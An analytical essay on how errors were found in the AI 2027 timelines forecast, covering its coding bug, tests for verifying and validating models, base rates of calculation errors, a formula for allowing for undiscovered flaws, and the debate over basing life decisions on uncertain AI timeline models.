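The grades vary widely between topics. The authors think the story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but its account of mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects and makes compute a national priority, was further off. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which had hardly changed in the survey they had chosen. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader objected that they were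 excusing a failed prediction with a personal impression, and they agreed that people should trust the survey more. They also noted that attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so leaving it out would have raised the pace and given an earlier date.

Applying one pace to the whole story assumes that real progress will continue at the same fraction of the story's speed. Most of the story's acceleration comes after AI automates coding, so the events graded so far provide little evidence about the pace of that later period.

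## How errors are found, and how far to trust a model that may contain more

Verifying a model means checking whether the program does what its authors intended. Validating it means checking whether it describes the world well enough for its purpose. The interpolation error in AI 2027 was a failure of verification, while the dispute over superexponential growth is about validation.

A model can pass a check of its arithmetic and still fail a check of its assumptions. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and how it conducts heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. As Ord and colleagues explain, nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside. Checking Kelvin's arithmetic would not have revealed this missing source of heat.

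A model is easier to validate when the event it predicts comes soon. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, so they learned at once that something was wrong with their model. A forecast for 2035 can't be checked that way for years, and until then critics have to test it indirectly.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
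| Comparing code with its description | Differences between the two | A mistake that appears in both |
| Extreme inputs | Equations that break outside their usual range | Faults at ordinary values |
| Backcast | Equations that contradict the past | Curves that match the past and fail later |
| Independent refitting | A faulty fit or a badly rounded number | Bad data or the wrong type of equation |
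| Rebuilding the model | Assumptions nobody had noticed | Guesses that both versions share |
| Comparing inputs with the authors' other statements | Inputs that contradict each other | Beliefs that are consistent but wrong |

### What the tests caught and missed

Comparing code with its description works best when the description contains equations. titotal found almost none in the AI 2027 write-up, but he still discovered from the code that the simulation never used the RE-Bench curve fit. This method couldn't expose the interpolation error, because the published sentence about interpolation matched the faulty code and only Lifland knew that he had meant something else.

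Extreme inputs can expose faults that don't appear in ordinary use. Ord and colleagues mention a bug that was in a Java search routine for nine years and appeared only when someone searched a very large list. The best-known example for timeline models is the Reddit user's test with a 15-nanosecond time horizon. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that a great way to fix a model is to play with it until it gives a stupid result, then find out why. His explanation for the Reddit user's result is that the forecasters chose their probabilities of acceleration for a world in which AI could already do tasks lasting minutes. He suggests switching the acceleration off below that level.

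He also thought the fault didn't matter for the published forecast, because every run started from 15 minutes. He was right about the nanosecond case, but the curve is nearly as insensitive to realistic mistakes, such as a tenfold error in METR's task lengths.

An extreme input can also make the correct formula look worse than the faulty one. Suppose someone had entered exactly 1 for the present research speed-up multiplier, meaning that AI doesn't help with research yet. The faulty interpolation would have given a smooth curve from 1 to 8.5. The formula Lifland intended would have failed because it divides by the present multiplier minus 1, which is zero.

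titotal ran his backcast to see whether the model agreed with the past, which is a test of validation, and it led to the discovery of a coding error. Mowshowitz had doubted that the curves needed to match the past at all. They describe a feedback loop that had barely begun, he argued, and designing equations that also work backwards didn't seem worth the effort. The bug is a good argument against him, since a backcast before publication would probably have exposed it. A bad backcast is more informative than a good one, though, because many different curves match METR's data.

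The refit of the Chinchilla scaling law by Besiroglu and colleagues revealed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The refit used DeepMind's equation and data from the same training runs, so it couldn't show whether the equation had the right form or the measurements were accurate.

Rebuilding a model helps most when different people choose the equations and inputs. Suppose two models each have a 40% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 16%. If both models depend on the same doubtful measurement, the chance could be as high as 40%. The AI Futures Model had most of its authors in common with its predecessor, and both used METR's time horizons. Even Kwa's simpler model used some inputs from other timeline models.

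Comparing a model's inputs with the forecasters' other statements requires no new data. titotal noticed that the benchmarks-and-gaps method assumed a doubling time of about three months by the time AI matched the best humans on RE-Bench, down from 4.5 months at the start. The forecasters had lowered it partly because superexponential growth would have shortened the doublings by then. But they also used the lower figure in the exponential runs, where the doubling time is constant by definition. They later agreed that this wasn't ideal and said they had wanted one estimate for both cases. They thought it made little difference to the results.

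Inputs that look odd together are worth asking the forecasters about, but they aren't always contradictory. In the time-horizon method, Lifland required a horizon about 80 times as long as Jurkovic did. Yet in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, both chose half a month for an intermediate level, at which AI can do clearly specified projects of up to 10,000 lines of code. titotal found this strange but didn't pursue it, while Mowshowitz asked how the two sets of thresholds fitted together. Lifland and Jurkovic may have agreed about clearly specified projects and disagreed about how much harder real work is.

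### How common errors are

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they collected figures from other kinds of work. Audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real-world use. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. These figures come from 1998 and 2004 and don't show how many of the errors affected a conclusion.

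Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that people who assess risks are more careful, and consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake reasonable for each simple calculation. The AI 2027 timelines program had about 300 lines. If each line had that chance of containing a mistake, the program would have a 26% chance of containing at least one, and a 3,000-line program would have a 95% chance. These figures are rough, because a line of code isn't quite the same as a simple calculation and testing removes some mistakes.

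Serious flaws can also go unnoticed for years. A particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it couldn't destroy the Earth. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

### What makes errors easier to find

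titotal could test the AI 2027 forecast because its authors had published the code and parameters, and because the program was short. Lifland also checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, although he disagreed with much of it.

The authors had asked for criticism. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Peter Johnson and titotal each received $500, which is little for the work involved, since titotal's critique was almost as long as the write-up it criticised. A bounty of this size probably matters more as a sign that the authors welcome corrections than as payment.

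Hundreds of people reviewed the text of AI 2027 before publication, but the coding error remained. Most reviewers of a scenario have no reason to run the program behind it.

Public attention also helped expose the mistake. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and he examined it only after a video about it had received millions of views. The same mistake in an obscure model might still be undetected. If a model's code is private, outsiders can't run most of these tests, so a forecast may have no known errors only because nobody has been able to check it.

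The economist Tyler Cowen thought the episode showed that such forecasts need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that public criticism of this kind is peer review, and that it had worked. A reader objected in the comments that journals review papers before publication, whereas most people who will ever read AI 2027 had already done so before anyone corrected it. The reader also listed safeguards that a forum discussion lacks, such as conflict-of-interest statements and proper version control.

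The point about versions is fair, since Lifland apologised for posting his May 2025 revision without announcing it, and titotal had written most of his critique about the earlier version before he saw the revision. But formal review doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic, since the 11% of results that were flawed came from two leading journals.

Some errors are harder to notice because their results look right. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the desired answer instead of the correct one. Lifland and Kokotajlo at first found the results of the faulty interpolation reasonable. Lifland has also said he tried not to adjust the parameters to fit his existing beliefs but probably did to some extent. As a remedy, Ord and colleagues propose splitting the work between a "blue" team that makes an objective assessment and a "red" team that argues the opposite case,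 with several rounds of mutual criticism.

### Allowing for errors nobody has found

Ord and colleagues give a formula for including undiscovered errors in a probability. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability that the model gives, which is correct only if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. They also divide P(A) into three parts:

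P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means that the underlying theories are adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct.

The following example uses invented numbers. A model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by 2030. A reader thinks the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model a 70% chance if the theory is, and the calculations a 95% chance of being correct. P(A) is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 60%. If the reader thinks there is a 30% chance of an automated coder by 2030 even if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is:

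0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

With these numbers, proving that the code has no errors would raise P(A) only from 60% to 63%, because most of the doubt is about whether the model is adequate.

The next table keeps P(A) at 60% and varies the other two inputs.

| Model's probability | If P(X\|not A) is 10% | If it is 30% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 61% | 69% | 81% |
| 70% | 46% | 54% | 66% |
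| 8% | 9% | 17% | 29% |

The last row uses the probability that Bio Anchors gave for transformative AI by 2030. Possible errors matter most when a model gives an extreme probability, because almost any other estimate would be less extreme. Ord and colleagues developed the formula for very unlikely disasters, where the effect is far larger. In their example, a report gives a catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million.

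The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the argument is wrong in some unknown way. A forecaster can start from the probability they held before seeing the model, but a flawed model may still contain useful information. For example, the interpolation error moved Lifland's median by nine months, which doesn't justify discarding the rest of the program.

The possible errors aren't symmetrical either. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that AI could arrive much later than AI 2027 suggested, but not much earlier. In mid-2025, a forecast of 2027 could be too late by at most two years, but too early by decades. An unknown flaw may be equally likely to make the forecast too early or too late, but the largest errors would all make it too early.

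P(A) also depends on what counts as sound. For Ord and colleagues, theories and models need only be adequate for their purpose, not exactly correct. If an adequate model is one whose median is within a year of a corrected version's, the April 2025 time-horizon model failed, because the corrections moved its median by 27 months. If an adequate model only has to get the decade right, nobody knows yet whether this one did.

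Forecasters already make this kind of adjustment informally. Lifland, for example, set his own date for an automated coder later than his model's, partly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. Writing out the formula lets other people see which part of the judgement they disagree with, though it doesn't make the judgement more accurate.

### The dispute over acting on flawed models

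titotal had a broader objection to how people used AI 2027. As a physicist, he expects a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and he thought this one had neither. He has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. He is against people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them", which he said he had seen happen. He declined to offer a forecast of his own, since he thought precise dates would only make people overconfident, and advised making plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty.

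Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines whether or not they have a good model. Lifland's example is law school, which costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career. A prospective student might estimate a 10% chance that AGI arrives during the course and decide to go anyway, but one who refuses to consider AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that no timeline model can be as reliable as a physical one, but argue that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

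*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that rough and contested probabilities of AI risk are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. It compares the situation to that of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s engineers, who had no large statistical trials to support their warnings.

This shows that people need some estimate, but not that a particular model improves the one they already have. The AI 2027 model, for example, helped move Lifland's median for AGI four years earlier, and the corrections and the rebuild helped move it back. By his own judgement at the end of 2025, the flawed model had made his forecast worse for about a year. He has since moved to an earlier date again, so it is too soon to say which estimate was best.

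His forecasting experience gave him some protection, because he had already set his own date later than the model's to allow for delays that the model left out. Readers who saw only the graphs couldn't make that adjustment. titotal worried that these readers would mistake the results for rigorous extrapolation, and the authors have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

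Lifland and Kokotajlo also defended their model as the "least bad" one available. Mowshowitz agrees that this isn't enough, because a model must reach some minimum quality to be useful, but he thinks AI 2027 did. It moved him modestly towards earlier dates, although his median remained well after 2027. He thinks titotal's criticisms change the dates but leave the basic picture intact. But the dates may be what matters to someone choosing a career, and Mowshowitz himself considers 2028 very different from 2029.

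*AI 2027*, a page of a wiki about Scott Alexander's blog, takes a more cautious view. It recommends seeking out even error-laden forecasts when there is little else to go on, but treating them "lightly, as small updates". This suits a reader who can't check the code but has some other basis for a forecast.

### Whether doing nothing assumes a timeline

Someone who works in AI governance replied to titotal that staying in one's present job is also a bet. On this view, people who saved less or postponed having children because of AI 2027 had made reasonable hedges, since they could recover if AI came late. The argument is more convincing for savings than for children, because not everyone who postpones having children can have them later.

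However, doing nothing doesn't always depend on a forecast. Suppose a plan gains G if AI arrives late and loses L if it arrives early. The plan is worthwhile if the probability of early arrival is below G ÷ (G + L). The next table applies this threshold to three invented plans. It uses the probabilities of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 that Lifland's time-horizon model gave before and after the corrections.

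| Gain if late | Loss if early | Worthwhile below | Expected result at 55% | Expected result at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20% | −35 | −10 |
| 40 | 60 | 40% | −15 | +10 |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | +25 | +50 |

The corrections change the decision only for the middle plan, so someone using the faulty model would have made the same choice for the other two. Carrying on with the third plan assumes only that the chance of early arrival is below 80%, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast date.

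Choosing a robust plan still requires a rough forecast. Lifland points out that "extreme uncertainty" could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 1% chance within ten years. It could also mean giving some weight to the much earlier dates that people at AI companies expect. A plan that is robust under the first reading may fail badly under the second.

In some kinds of work, no single plan suits both early and late AGI dates. The governance worker gave the example that someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend the first decade building expertise. A compromise could be a poor choice in both cases. titotal's advice is easiest to follow when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, which is also when an error in a timeline model does the least damage.
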